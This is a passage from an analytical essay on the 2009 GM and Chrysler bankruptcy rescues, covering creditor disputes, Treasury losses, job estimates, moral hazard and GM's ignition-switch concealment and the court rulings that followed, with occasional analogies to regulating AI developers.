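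Roe and Skeel also warned that if other courts followed the Chrysler case, the danger of disrupting lending markets for troubled firms in hard times would be "more than small". Zywicki, a critic of the government's role in both bankruptcies, worried more that politicians might use them as a template for other industries with powerful interest groups, because the rescue had been a political success despite its "dubious legality".

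Defenders argue that critics were describing ordinary Chapter 11 practice. Lubben (2009), in *No Big Deal*, argues that quick sales controlled by a lender had been mainstream for a decade. According to Baird, over half of large Chapter 11 cases by then involved some kind of sale. Lehman Brothers had sold its main American business to Barclays within five days of filing in September 2008. Lenders who finance a bankrupt firm normally have great power over what happens to it. Roe and Chung, in *How the Chrysler Reorganization Was Different*, cite a quip from a congressional review of the case that such lenders follow the "Golden Rule" that whoever has the gold makes the rules.

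Baird (2011), in *Car Trouble*, agrees that the government acted as any large creditor in control of its debtor might. But he thinks the two cases posed different legal problems, because the government held a different position among each firm's creditors. At GM, the Treasury was a major secured lender and used its loans to bid for the business, much as a private bank would. At Chrysler, the Treasury's January loan ranked behind the $6.9 billion of senior debt secured by the factories, so a junior lender was pushing through a sale that did not repay the senior lenders in full. Since large firms now routinely sell themselves in bankruptcy, Baird thinks courts should concentrate on preventing abuses by the creditor in control.

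The defenders are right that neither the speed nor the lender's control was new, but the Treasury's aims were unusual. A private lender wants its money back, but the Treasury's staff did not expect Chrysler to repay its bankruptcy loan, and the government was also trying to save jobs. A private lender would give shares to a junior creditor only if it needed something from that creditor. The new Chrysler needed the union because it could not build cars without its members, and the union agreed to lower pay for new hires and six years without a strike. It is much less clear that the company had to give the VEBA a $4.6 billion note and most of its shares to get the union's cooperation, since autoworkers had few other jobs to go to in 2009, which weakened their bargaining position.

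At the end of his testimony, Baird said he did not want the bidding rules to become normal, but he believed that only aggressive use of bankruptcy could have kept the firms alive at the lowest cost to taxpayers. That defence depends on the firms being insolvent. It would not justify a government forcing a quick sale of an AI developer with plenty of cash, because a healthy business is not rapidly losing value.

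### Did unionised firms have to pay more to borrow?

If Roe and Skeel were right about the danger, lenders should have started charging higher interest to firms with strong unions. Suppose investors think such a firm has a 10 percent chance of going bankrupt in the next year, and that they would lose half their money if it did. They expect to lose $5 on every $100 they lend. If the Chrysler case convinces them that the union would be paid first and that they would lose 70 percent, the expected loss rises to $7, so they would want about two percentage points more interest.

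Investors could also have drawn the opposite lesson, that the government would rescue unionised firms. If they now think the chance of bankruptcy is 6 percent, and they would still lose 70 percent in a bankruptcy, their expected loss is only $4.20 per $100 lent. The firm could then borrow more cheaply than before Chrysler.

Economists tested this by comparing the bonds of more and less unionised firms around the time of the Chrysler case. Roe and Chung note that the two main studies got different results. Anginer and Warburton, in *The Chrysler Effect*, found no sign that bondholders of highly unionised firms had reacted badly. If anything, those bonds did better, which they took as a sign that investors expected government support. Blaylock, Edwards and Stanfield, in *The Role of Government in the Labor-Creditor Relationship*, found that firms in more unionised industries had lower bond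 returns and higher yields, as they would if lenders feared losing their priority in repayment.

Lenders may have had both fears and hopes, and a bond's price reflects only their combined effect. The effect of the Chrysler case is also hard to isolate because bond markets were recovering quickly from the financial crisis in the spring of 2009. The riskiest firms' bonds moved the most, so the result can depend heavily on which firms a researcher uses for comparison. The studies don't establish either that the case made borrowing more expensive for unionised firms in general or that lenders ignored it.

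### The Delphi pensions

GM's bankruptcy led to a separate fairness dispute between two groups of retirees from Delphi, a supplier that had once been GM's parts business. Delphi's pension funds were short of money, and the Pension Benefit Guaranty Corporation, a federal insurer, took them over in the summer of 2009. The insurer pays pensions only up to a legal limit, so some retirees stood to lose part of their income.

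When GM spun off Delphi, it promised the UAW that it would make up the difference for the union's members if this ever happened. It later made similar promises to two other unions. The new GM kept these promises, but Delphi's roughly 20,000 salaried retirees had no such agreement and got no top-up. Suppose a UAW factory worker and a salaried manager had each earned a pension of $3,000 a month, and the insurer paid each $2,000. The worker would get another $1,000 from GM, and the manager would get nothing more.

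The salaried retirees said the government had favoured the unions. The government was financing GM and was about to become its majority owner, and the Treasury secretary sat on the pension insurer's board. The government's defenders replied that GM had a contract with the unions and needed their members to build its cars. The new GM was free to keep its union agreements, just as the new Chrysler had chosen which suppliers' contracts to keep.

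In 2013 the special inspector general for TARP concluded that the auto task force had influenced GM's decision to pay the top-ups. That weakens the claim that GM's choice was purely commercial, although GM might well have honoured the agreements anyway to avoid labour unrest. The salaried retirees sued the insurer over how it had ended their pension plan. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 2020, and the Supreme Court declined to hear their case in January 2022.

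## Did the rescue work, and what did it cost?

GM and Chrysler both survived, and the government recovered about $70 billion of the $80 billion it put into the industry. Whether that was a success depends partly on the goal. The Congressional Oversight Panel (2011) criticized the Treasury for citing conflicting goals at different times, such as saving jobs, getting the best return for taxpayers and quickly returning the firms to private owners. Ron Bloom of the auto task force had said the primary measure of success was the amount of money recovered. In 2014, after the Treasury had sold its GM shares at a loss, a spokesman said its goal at GM "was never to make a profit" but to help save the industry, according to the Washington Examiner's *U.S. lost $11.2 billion in GM bailout, latest TARP report says*.

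### What the Treasury put in and got back

The table gives the Treasury's accounts in billions of dollars. The GMAC row comes from the Congressional Research Service (2015) and the others from Canis and Webel. Small differences are due to rounding.

| Company | Put in | Principal recovered | Interest, dividends and other income | Result on principal alone | Result with income |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
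| GM | 50.2 | 39.0 | 0.8 | −11.2 | −10.4 |
| Chrysler | 10.9 | 7.9 | 1.7 | −2.9 | −1.3 |
| GMAC | 17.2 | 14.7 | 4.9 | −2.5 | +2.4 |
| Chrysler Financial | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.02 | 0 | +0.02 |
| Total | 79.8 | 63.1 | 7.4 | −16.7 | −9.3 |

The totals match the Treasury's final accounting of December 2014, which F&I and Showroom's *Government Loses $9.26 Billion on Auto Bailout* reports as $79.69 billion paid out and $70.43 billion recovered.

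Published figures for the loss on GM differ because they count different things.

- **$11.2 billion** is the inspector general's figure. It leaves out interest and dividends, and it includes $826 million that the old company still owed the Treasury, which the Treasury wrote off in March 2014.
- **About $10.5 billion** is the Treasury's figure from December 2013, before that write-off. Canis and Webel get almost the same result, $10.4 billion, by counting interest and dividends as money recovered. The write-off and the income were both about $0.8 billion, so the two methods happen to agree.
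- **$11.3 billion** follows from Goolsbee and Krueger's figures of $51.0 billion put in and $39.7 billion recovered. They probably include $884 million that the Treasury lent GM to buy shares in GMAC, which the table counts under GMAC.

The Treasury lost $2.93 billion in principal on Chrysler, or about $1.3 billion after counting interest and other income. Nearly all of the loss came from loans made before and during the bankruptcy. According to *The Rescue of the US Auto Industry, Module C*, the Treasury wrote off $1.6 billion of its January 2009 loan and recovered only $160 million of the $1.89 billion it lent during the case. The new Chrysler repaid everything it borrowed afterward, with interest. The Washington Examiner's *Gov't report says US lost $11.2B on GM bailout* puts the cost of the Chrysler rescue at $12.5 billion, but that figure includes about $2 billion that Chrysler never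 borrowed.

The GMAC rescue turned out better than officials expected. In January 2013 the White House budget office still forecast a loss of $5.5 billion, according to SIGTARP (2013), the special inspector general for TARP. The inspector general also complained that GMAC had used some of its rescue money to cover losses on subprime mortgages, although the Treasury had invested in the company to keep car loans flowing.

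These accounts don't adjust for the time the Treasury waited to be repaid. If it lends Harlow Motors, the invented carmaker, $100 million and gets exactly $100 million back four years later, the accounts show no loss. But an investor who could have earned 5 percent a year elsewhere would have valued that repayment at only $82 million when the loan was made. The Congressional Budget Office (2024) discounts repayments in this way and also adjusts for the risk the government took. Its final estimate of the cost of the auto rescue is $12 billion. In 2009 it had forecast a loss of $40 billion, and by early 2011 it had lowered that forecast to $19 billion (Congressional Oversight Panel, 2011).

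The Treasury could have lost less by waiting. It sold its GM shares for between $27.50 and $38.32 each, and the price reached nearly $42 two weeks after the last sale. At $42 each, the 500 million shares it kept after GM's return to the stock market would have brought in about $21 billion instead of $15.7 billion, cutting the loss on GM roughly in half. But nobody could have known the price would rise, and selling so many shares at once would have pushed it down.

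The accounts also leave out a tax concession. A company that changes hands in bankruptcy normally cannot use its old losses to reduce its future taxes. The Internal Revenue Service ruled that ownership through TARP did not count as such a change, so the new GM could set about $45 billion of the old company's losses and other costs against its profits for up to 20 years. At the 35 percent federal tax rate of the time, using all of them would have saved GM almost $16 billion, more than the Treasury's recorded loss on the company. Canis and Webel point out that this should have raised GM's share price, so the Treasury would have recovered some of the lost tax when it sold its shares, while the other shareholders kept the rest.

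### The industry's recovery

Vehicle and parts makers employed 623,300 people in June 2009, when the recession ended. By July 2014 they had added 256,000 jobs, nearly 60 percent of all the manufacturing jobs the country gained in those five years, according to Goolsbee and Krueger. Car and parts dealers added another 225,000. In the previous recovery, employment in vehicle making fell steadily.

These figures include Ford, foreign-owned plants and independent suppliers, so they don't measure how many jobs the rescue saved. GM probably accounted for few of the new jobs. Its American workforce fell from 91,000 in 2008 to 75,000 just after its bankruptcy, and its North American workforce grew only from 96,000 at the end of 2010 to 101,000 at the end of 2012.

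GM was soon making money, earning $7.0 billion before interest and taxes in 2010, $8.3 billion in 2011 and $7.9 billion in 2012. Chrysler took longer. It reported a profit for the first quarter of 2010, but the Center for Automotive Research's *The Impact on the U.S. Economy of the Successful Automaker Bankruptcies* (2010) shows a loss of about $0.5 billion over the first nine months of that year.

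GM's and Chrysler's shares of U.S. vehicle sales moved in opposite directions. Canis and Webel give these percentages.

| Company | 2000 | 2009 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM | 28.1 | 19.9 | 17.9 |
| Ford | 23.1 | 16.1 | 15.9 |
| Toyota | 9.3 | 17.0 | 14.4 |
| Chrysler | 11.7 | 8.9 | 11.6 |
| Honda | 6.6 | 11.0 | 9.8 |

Goolsbee and Krueger feared that saving Chrysler would cost GM customers, and they see some support for this in the figures. But GM also dropped four brands after 2009, and Toyota and Honda together lost more market share than GM and Ford did. Chrysler could have won its new customers from any of these companies.

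### How much of the recovery was luck?

Goolsbee and Krueger think the biggest factor was that Americans started buying cars again. To see how unusual the rebound was, they built a statistical model that predicts quarterly car sales from economic growth, unemployment, population growth, banks' willingness to lend to consumers, and the level and variability of petrol prices, using data from 1977 to 2007. In the model, each extra percentage point of unemployment went with about 1.15 million fewer sales a year.

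Together these factors explained 72 percent of the variation in sales. The researchers then used the model to predict sales after 2007, a period they had not used to fit it. It predicted the collapse and most of the rebound, but by the end of 2014 cars were selling at a rate 1.8 million a year higher than predicted. Goolsbee and Krueger attribute part of the gap to people who had put off buying a car during the recession. They estimate that normal sales would be about 15.6 million a year, which they consider "probably just large enough" to support GM, Ford and Chrysler.

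Chrysler's market share rose by 3.5 percentage points between 2009 and early 2014, while industry sales rose from 9.5 million to 16.5 million vehicles a year. If industry sales had stayed at 9.5 million, Chrysler would have needed a gain of 12.4 points to sell as many vehicles as it did.

This comparison makes Chrysler's own improvement look smaller than it was, because a larger share is worth more in a larger market. At 8.8 percent of 9.5 million, Chrysler would sell about 836,000 vehicles a year. At 12.3 percent of 16.5 million, it would sell about 2.03 million. The increase of 1.19 million has three parts:

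- 616,000 from the growth of the market, if Chrysler had kept its old share.
- 333,000 from the larger share, if the market had not grown.
- 245,000 from having a larger share of the added sales, which required both.

Market growth by itself accounts for about half of the increase in Chrysler's sales, and the company's larger market share accounts for a little over a quarter. GM sold roughly 700,000 more vehicles in 2013 than in 2009 entirely because the market grew by about half. Its share fell by two points over the same period.

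GM had lost money before the rescue even when demand was strong. Americans bought 16.5 million vehicles in 2006, yet GM lost $2.0 billion that year, after losing $10.4 billion in 2005. In 2010, when the Center for Automotive Research still considered sales weak, GM made a large profit. By then it had shed most of its old debt and closed plants. Goolsbee and Krueger report that labour costs at GM and Chrysler were roughly in line with those at Honda's and Toyota's American plants. Lower costs probably explain most of GM's first profits, and the rebound in demand helped to sustain them.

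The rebound also shows why Obama's advisers were right to reject GM's February 2009 plan. GM had forecast that Americans would buy 16 million vehicles in 2012 and that 20 percent of them would be GM's. They bought 14.4 million, and GM's share was 17.6 percent. GM therefore sold about 2.5 million vehicles instead of 3.2 million, even though the recovery in car sales was unusually strong.

### What would have happened without a rescue?

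The Center for Automotive Research tried to measure this in November 2010. It used REMI, a computer model of the US economy that simulates how one industry's losses spread to others and how people move to find work. It compared the quick bankruptcies that took place with a long, disorderly bankruptcy that would have ended with both firms liquidated. The center had made the same comparison in May 2009, but now it had actual economic data for 2009 and most of 2010.

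| | 2009 | 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs lost with the quick bankruptcies | 193,000 | 171,000 |
| Jobs lost with liquidation | 1,329,000 | 486,000 |
| Jobs preserved by the rescue | 1,136,000 | 314,000 |
| Personal income preserved | $71.9 billion | $24.6 billion |
| Benefit to the federal budget | $21.6 billion | $7.0 billion |

The budget benefit is the income tax and Social Security contributions the government would have lost, plus the unemployment benefits and similar payments it would have had to make. Adding the two years' job figures together would double-count anyone out of work in both years. Most of the lost jobs would have come back by the second year, even in the liquidation scenario.

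The researchers concluded that the public would break even within two years if the Treasury recovered 57 cents of each dollar it still had invested in November 2010. The Treasury later recovered about 75 cents, not counting interest and dividends.

Several of the researchers' assumptions could be wrong. They ran their model as if the government would do nothing extra to offset the damage. The government would probably have spent more if a million additional people had lost their jobs, which would have saved some of those jobs. The model therefore probably makes the liquidation look worse than it would have been. The researchers also assumed that the economy would recover at its average pace over the previous 15 years, which makes the liquidation look better, and they thought that pace was too optimistic for 2010.

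A later study by the same centre found that the rescue saved 2.6 million jobs in 2009 and $105.3 billion for the public budget, according to myAutoWorld's *Treasury Sells Final Shares of GM Common Stock*. The budget figure is almost four times the centre's 2010 estimate. The job figure is close to its forecast from before the rescue, which assumed that foreign-owned plants would also have to stop production.

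Even on the smaller estimate, the rescue probably paid for itself if the alternative was liquidation. The Treasury lost $9.3 billion, about a third of the $28.6 billion budget benefit. If the benefit is proportional to the number of jobs saved, the rescue would break even by saving about 370,000 jobs in 2009 and 100,000 in 2010. Using the Congressional Budget Office's cost of $12 billion, it would have to save about 480,000 jobs in 2009 and 130,000 in 2010. David Wyss of Standard & Poor's, whose forecast was among the lowest made before the rescue, expected about 500,000 job losses.

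But the centre did not estimate what would have happened if the government had guaranteed private loans and left the rest to an ordinary bankruptcy, as Todd Zywicki and Mitt Romney proposed. If that had kept GM running, most of these jobs would have survived anyway, and the benefit of the government's more expensive approach would have been much smaller. The centre also did not estimate the effect of liquidating Chrysler alone. Its customers could have bought from GM or Ford instead, so saving Chrysler probably preserved fewer jobs than its size suggests.

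### Who bore the losses?

GM's shareholders lost everything, and so did Chrysler's owners, Daimler and Cerberus. Other groups' recoveries varied a lot, and the next table gives rough estimates for each group. The estimates for GM's shares and the bondholders' warrants are based on the prices the Treasury got for its own shares.

| Group | Owed or put in | Recovered | Cents on the dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
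| Treasury, at Chrysler | $10.9 billion | $9.6 billion | 88 |
| Treasury, at GM | $50.2 billion | $39.8 billion | 79 |
| Chrysler's VEBA, the retiree health trust | $8 billion to $10.6 billion | $8.3 billion | 78 to 103 |
| GM's VEBA | About $20 billion | $16.2 billion to $19.1 billion | 81 to 95 |
| GM's bondholders | $27 billion | $6.9 billion to $11.0 billion | 26 to 41 |
| Chrysler's senior lenders | $6.9 billion | $2.0 billion | 29 |

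The figure for Chrysler's VEBA adds the $3.65 billion that Fiat paid for the trust's shares in January 2014 to the trust's $4.6 billion note, and assumes that Chrysler paid the note in full. GM's VEBA received $6.5 billion of preferred stock, a $2.5 billion note and ordinary shares. The table counts all three at full value but leaves out the trust's warrants. The bondholders' figure is too high because they shared that amount with old GM's other unsecured creditors.

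The retirees' trusts therefore recovered a much larger part of their claims than the lenders did. Chrysler's trust took a real risk, because its shares would have been worthless if the company had failed again, and most of Obama's advisers expected it to. Goolsbee and Krueger argue that GM's bondholders still did much better than they would have without the government's help. Advisers had estimated that all of GM would bring in no more than $10 billion in a liquidation, and secured lenders would have had first claim on most of that.

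Even a trust that recovers most of its claim can pay retirees less than they were promised. More than 330,000 GM retirees and surviving spouses had their health benefits cut, and Chrysler's retirees lost benefits too. GM eliminated more than 20,000 jobs, and Chrysler closed more than a dozen plants. The two firms also dropped almost 1,900 dealers.

Some of the largest cuts fell on people who did not yet work for Chrysler and had no say in the deal. Longtime union members earned about $29 an hour, while new hires earned about half that until the company raised their pay to $17 in 2011. New hires also got a retirement savings account instead of a traditional pension, which pays a fixed income for life, so they carry the risk that their investments do badly.

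The rescue preserved existing pensions, one of its largest benefits and one that does not appear in the Treasury's accounts. If both firms had closed, the federal pension insurer would have had to take over their pension plans, and many retirees could have lost part of their income, as Delphi's salaried retirees did. Chrysler's pension funds were still short of money when the Treasury sold its shares, but the shortfall no longer threatened the company.

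The Center for Automotive Research did not include pensions in its budget estimate either. According to the Economic Policy Institute's *By Saving Billions in Retiree Health and Pension Benefits*, these savings made the rescue a bigger success than Goolsbee and Krueger had acknowledged. The institute had union leaders on its board, which gave it a reason to stress benefits for retirees, but it was right about the omission.

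### Did the rescue reward bad management?

The Congressional Oversight Panel warned in 2011 that the rescue had left a "long-run threat" of moral hazard, the tendency to take bigger risks when you expect someone else to pay for the losses. If carmakers expect a rescue, they have less reason to save cash for a recession.

How much an expected rescue weakens a firm's reason to guard against a crash depends on what the rescue does to the people who make the decisions. Suppose Harlow's shares are worth $100 million, and there is a 5 percent chance each year of a crash that would bankrupt the firm. For $2 million a year, Harlow can keep a credit line that would get it through a crash. If the shareholders would otherwise lose everything, the credit line saves them an expected $5 million a year, so it is worth buying. If they expect a rescue that leaves their shares worth $70 million, the credit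 line saves them only $1.5 million a year, so they would rather go without it.

GM's shareholders lost everything and its chief executive lost his job, so the rescue gave owners and managers little reason to be careless. But GM's bondholders recovered some of their money when they might have lost it all, so lenders may check less carefully before they next lend to a carmaker. Studies of bond prices after the Chrysler case do not settle whether this happened.

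GM's shareholders lost everything because the company owed far more than it owned. A dangerous but profitable AI firm would still have valuable shares, so restructuring it would not automatically penalize its owners for the risks they had taken.

Ford is the obvious comparison because it raised cash in 2006 and started restructuring before the crisis. Goolsbee and Krueger call the contrast with GM and Chrysler a "stark reminder" of how much good management matters. But Ford lost $12.6 billion in 2006, more than six times as much as GM, so its managers had a stronger reason to raise cash while banks were still lending.

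The rescue put Ford at a disadvantage in one way, because Ford still had to repay what it had borrowed while a court and the Treasury relieved GM and Chrysler of most of their debts. GM also got its tax concession. But Ford earned $2.7 billion in 2009 and $6.4 billion in the first nine months of 2010, when GM earned $4.8 billion. Ford also kept its suppliers, which it had feared losing if its rivals closed. Its owners kept their shares and its managers kept their jobs, so a carmaker's managers looking back at 2009 would have had good reason to prefer Ford's position to GM's.

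## Did the restructuring fix GM's safety problem?

The restructuring did not fix GM's safety problem. In February 2014, two months after the Treasury sold its last GM shares, the company began recalling small cars with an ignition switch that could slip out of position while the car was moving, cutting the engine and disabling the airbags. GM engineers had known before the switch went into production in 2002 that it turned too easily. The new GM left debts, brands and dealers behind in the 2009 bankruptcy, but it offered jobs to all of the old company's non-union staff, so the people and committees that had mishandled the switch moved to the new company.

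### How the defect worked

The ignition switch in the Chevrolet Cobalt, the Saturn Ion and several related models took less twisting force, or torque, to turn than GM's own specification required. A knock from the driver's knee or the weight of a heavy keychain could turn the key from "run" to "accessory" while the car was moving.

The engine then stopped, and the driver lost power steering and power brakes, which made the car much harder to control. The airbags lost power too. According to the Second Circuit's *In re Motors Liquidation Co* (2016), three teenagers were riding in a 2005 Cobalt in October 2006 when the driver lost control. The car left the road and hit a utility box and trees. Its airbags never inflated, and two of the teenagers died.

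GM first linked the ignition switch to 13 deaths and later acknowledged 15. IndustryWeek's *GM Reaches Settlement After Criminal Ignition Probe* (2015) gives 124 confirmed deaths and 275 serious injuries, the totals that GM's independent compensation fund accepted. WKBW's *GM settles criminal case for $900 million* puts the deaths at 169 or more. The fund's total is probably the most useful, because the fund examined individual claims and GM had a reason to keep its own count low.

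### What did GM know, and when?

Much of the history comes from Anton Valukas, a lawyer whom GM hired in March 2014 to find out why the recall had taken so long. He had ties to the company. Insurance Journal (2014) describes him as chairman of the law firm that served as GM's outside counsel, and prosecutors later addressed their settlement agreement to him as one of GM's lawyers. But his findings were harsh, and both GM and the people suing it relied on them in court.

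GM began developing the ignition switch in 1997, and the prototypes kept failing torque tests. One engineer wrote that he was "tired of the switch from hell". According to CTV News' *General Motors ignition switch recall timeline*, Ray DeGiorgio, the engineer responsible, approved the design in February 2002 although the supplier said it did not meet the specification. GM approved it for production three months later.

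Customers complained almost at once that their cars were stalling, sometimes at highway speed. GM rated the problem 3 on a scale from 1 (most severe) to 4 (least severe) and treated it as a matter of customer satisfaction, which made even a cheap repair hard to justify. In 2004 and 2005 its engineers considered several solutions and rejected them, partly because of cost. One of these, a change to the head of the key, would have prevented many of the stalls for less than a dollar a car, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announces Criminal Charges Against General Motors*. In December 2005 GM sent its dealers a bulletin about the switch but did not warn its customers.

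Mary Barra, GM's chief executive from January 2014, said Valukas had found no evidence that any employee traded safety against cost, according to Automotive World. But prosecutors said that engineers had cited cost when they left the switch alone. Both can be true if the engineers thought they were saving money at the expense of convenience rather than safety.

They had little excuse for thinking so. At least some GM engineers understood by August 2001 that turning off the ignition could disable the airbags. Valukas (2014) explains in *Report to Board of Directors of General Motors Company* that GM also had a committee of engineers from different parts of the vehicle, meant to recognise when a problem in one system affected another. The Center for Auto Safety, a consumer group, objects in its *CAS Statement on GM Release of Valukas Report* that stalling was dangerous even without the airbag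 problem. Carmakers had recalled vehicles for stalling more than 300 times, and GM had once lost a court case on the question.

Reports of deaths reached GM's lawyers in late 2005 and 2006. Around April 2006 the engineers quietly strengthened the ignition switch but kept the old part number, so anyone comparing an older car with a newer one would have thought the switches were the same. In February 2007 the legal department received a Wisconsin state trooper's report on a crash. The trooper wrote that the ignition had apparently moved from "run" to "accessory" before the car hit trees, and that the front airbags had not deployed. The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), also told GM about airbag failures.

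By May 2009, GM's staff had concluded that a sudden loss of power explained the failures and that the switch was one of the two most likely causes. GM filed for bankruptcy on 1 June.

The new company repeated the old one's mistakes. Prosecutors say that by the spring of 2012 some of its engineers, supervisors and lawyers knew that the ignition switch could disable the airbags. Federal rules required GM to tell NHTSA about a safety defect within five days, but GM took about 20 months. Its staff kept the investigation outside the normal recall process while they worked out how to present the problem. Meanwhile, GM dealers were selling used cars with the faulty switch, and GM assured buyers that the ignition met all safety standards.

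GM was slow even to make the final decision to recall the cars. In *GM Consent Order Press Conference* (Friedman 2014), NHTSA's acting head recounts that a GM committee recommended a recall in December 2013. Executives met on 17 December without agreeing to report the defect, and did not meet again until 31 January. GM notified the agency a week later. It recalled about 700,000 cars in February and eventually 2.6 million worldwide. Some of the faulty switches had also been installed as replacement parts. The Congressional Research Service's *Policy Issues in the General Motors Vehicle Recall* reports that GM could not identify the 90,000 or so vehicles that had received them, so it recalled nearly 824,000.

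Valukas blamed GM's culture for much of the delay. Employees described the "GM nod", when everyone in a meeting endorsed a plan that nobody intended to carry out, and the "GM salute", crossed arms with fingers pointing at others. They also kept searching for the "root cause" of the crashes, which became a reason to do nothing in the meantime. Friedman adds that GM's training materials discouraged staff from using words such as "defect" and "dangerous".

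It is less clear how far up the company the knowledge went. Valukas concluded that Barra and other top officials knew few details. Friedman said that senior executives had received detailed briefings around the time of the 2012 findings. They may have been referring to different people, but neither account suggests that the new directors chosen in 2009 had asked the right questions.

### What did GM pay?

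In May 2014 GM agreed to pay NHTSA a $35 million penalty, which Foley & Lardner's *NHTSA and GM Agree to Resolve Timeliness Claims* says was the most the law allowed. That was about $13 per recalled car, or less than two days of GM's 2012 earnings before interest and taxes. A fine that small gives a carmaker little reason to report a defect early. GM also had to report safety issues to NHTSA for up to three years, which was probably a bigger burden than the fine.

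The criminal settlement of September 2015 cost much more. Prosecutors charged GM with wire fraud and with concealing the defect from its regulator, but agreed to drop both charges after three years if GM cooperated. GM admitted the facts, forfeited $900 million and accepted an independent monitor to review its recall process, its public statements about safety and how its staff shared engineering data. On the same day it set aside $575 million to settle many of the private lawsuits. Fifteen employees had already left the company over the defect, and GM had disciplined five more.

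The charges covered only the period from the spring of 2012 to February 2014, after the bankruptcy. Carrier Management (2014) had reported that prosecutors were also investigating whether GM committed bankruptcy fraud by not disclosing the switch in 2009, but they did not bring that charge. The settlement papers, attached to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York's *Verified Complaint* (2015), attribute all conduct before 10 July 2009 to the old company alone, and new GM admitted what old GM had done without accepting responsibility for it.

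### How did the sale protect the new GM from lawsuits?

The 2009 sale order let the new GM buy the business "free and clear" of claims against the old company, except those it chose to accept. Suppose a truck made by Harlow Motors, the invented carmaker, crashed in 2008 because its brakes failed, and the driver is owed $300,000. Without the bankruptcy, she could collect from Harlow. After the sale, a new company makes the trucks, and the sale order stops her from suing it. She has to claim against the old company, which pays unsecured creditors a third of what they are owed, so she gets $100,000. If she learns about the brakes only after the old company has paid out its money, she gets nothing.

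Bankruptcy law allows this because a buyer will pay more for a business without the old lawsuits, and the higher price goes to the creditors. This is fair to injured people only if they can share in the money or object to the terms.

New GM agreed to accept 15 categories of liability, including accidents that happened after the sale. It did not accept liability for accidents before the sale, or for the value that cars lost because of the faulty switch, which was estimated at $7 billion to $10 billion. Consumer groups, state attorneys general and accident victims objected to New GM's protection from liability in 2009, but Judge Gerber overruled them. Owners of cars with the faulty switch couldn't raise the defect in an objection because GM had not told them about it.

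Owners began suing the new GM in 2014, and the company asked Gerber to enforce the sale order. By then the trust that held old GM's remaining assets had handed out about 90 percent of its new GM shares. In April 2015 Gerber found that old GM should have notified the owners directly. He still barred most of their claims, because he would have approved the sale on the same terms even if they had objected. He also ruled that it was too late to take money from the trust. As a result, many owners whose rights had been violated had nobody to collect from.

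### Why did the Second Circuit let the owners sue?

The appeals court first ruled that the sale order could not cover claims by people who bought old GM's cars second-hand after the sale, because old GM had no connection with them. In an earlier case, the court had explained this limit by imagining a bankrupt company that had built 10,000 bridges, one of which would one day collapse. Nobody can say in advance who will be on that bridge, so a bankruptcy can't wipe out those people's claims. The order also could not cover claims about the new GM's own conduct, such as false statements that the cars were safe.

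The order did cover people who had owned their cars or crashed them before the sale, but it could bind them only if Old GM had properly notified them. The Constitution's guarantee of due process requires a bankrupt firm to directly notify anyone whose claim it knows about, or would know about if it were reasonably diligent. Newspaper notices are enough only for everyone else. Old GM had published notices in newspapers such as the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times*. The judges agreed with Gerber that Old GM knew or should have known about the switch. It also had many of the owners' addresses, because federal law requires carmakers to record the first buyer of every car.

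New GM's best argument was that a letter to owners would have changed nothing. The judges disagreed because the parties had negotiated the terms of the sale. State attorneys general had persuaded New GM to accept claims under "lemon laws", which protect buyers of cars that can't be repaired, even though they hadn't shown that the law required it. Owners with billions of dollars in claims would have had more bargaining power. The government was trying to restore buyers' confidence in GM, and the court put the cost of each day's delay at more than $125 million.

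| Claim against the new GM | Bankruptcy court, 2015 | Second Circuit, 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Crash before the sale, blamed on the switch | Barred | Can go ahead, because old GM gave no proper notice |
| Lost value of a car with the faulty switch | Barred | Can go ahead, for the same reason |
| Lost value of such a car, bought used after the sale | Barred | Can go ahead, because the order did not cover it |
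| The new GM's own conduct | Can go ahead | Can go ahead |
| Other defects in old GM's cars | Barred | Back to the lower court, which had not decided whether old GM knew |

The court admitted that nobody can know what the owners would have won in 2009. But the new GM had promised old GM's creditors extra shares if their claims exceeded $35 billion, which supports the court's conclusion. The claims came to about $32 billion. If the judge had allowed even half of the low estimate for the ignition switch claims, the total would have passed $35 billion, and disclosure would have changed the outcome without any bargaining.

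As the American Bankruptcy Institute points out, the court left open whether the new GM was legally responsible for the old company's defects, so the ruling did not establish that the new company owed anyone money. The ruling still shows that a bankrupt firm that hides a claim it knows about may leave its buyer without the protection the buyer paid for.

### Did the task force look for safety defects?

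The restructuring probably did not fix GM's safety problem, beyond dealing with the cost of lawsuits that GM already knew about. The fullest account is Bloomberg's *U.S. Government Said Unaware of GM Faulty Switches in Bailout* (2014), which cites unnamed people familiar with the talks. They said the task force met GM executives frequently in early 2009 to discuss product-liability claims, but did not examine future claims or particular models, and that nobody mentioned the faulty switch or the Cobalt. The task force spent more time on pensions, health care, brands and Europe. They said it would have considered leaving more money with the old company if the switch had come up.

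The balance sheet gave these officials little reason to investigate further. GM estimated its product liabilities worldwide at $934 million, about half of one percent of its $172 billion in liabilities. The task force was trying to find out whether GM could pay its bills, and even a large error in that estimate would not have changed the answer. A defect that had killed people but not yet led to many lawsuits barely appeared in the accounts. The danger from an AI system could be just as hard to see in its developer's accounts.

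Rattner and his colleague Harry Wilson both said they had not known about the faulty ignition. "We were not forensic accountants," Rattner said in Fox Business' *Auto task force members say were not aware of GM's faulty ignition*, adding that his team had about 40 days and could not find such a problem unless someone told them. Wilson said knowledge of the defect had stayed in the middle of the engineering department, among people who were "all folks we never met", according to Fleet Management Weekly.

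Both men had a reason to say that nobody could have known, but the dates support them. The task force had judged GM's plan in March 2009, and GM's staff tied the airbag failures to a loss of power by May.

### Could a more active owner have found it?

GM had failed to deal with the switch for seven years before the government owned any shares. The government's policy of staying out of GM's daily operations as a shareholder is one explanation for the long delay, but it did not create the problem. The Treasury owned about a third of the company when the concealment that prosecutors charged began in 2012.

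Rattner's explanation that outsiders could not have found the defect is convincing for his 40 days but not for the years that followed. Outsiders had already found parts of it. Newspapers had reported the stalls in 2005, a state trooper had described the mechanism, and NHTSA had asked GM about both the stalls and the airbags. The Center for Auto Safety says GM reported 2,004 death and injury claims on the recalled models to NHTSA through 2013. The count is limited evidence, because it includes crashes with other causes and NHTSA had the reports but did not order a recall, but the reports would have given an investigator a place to start.

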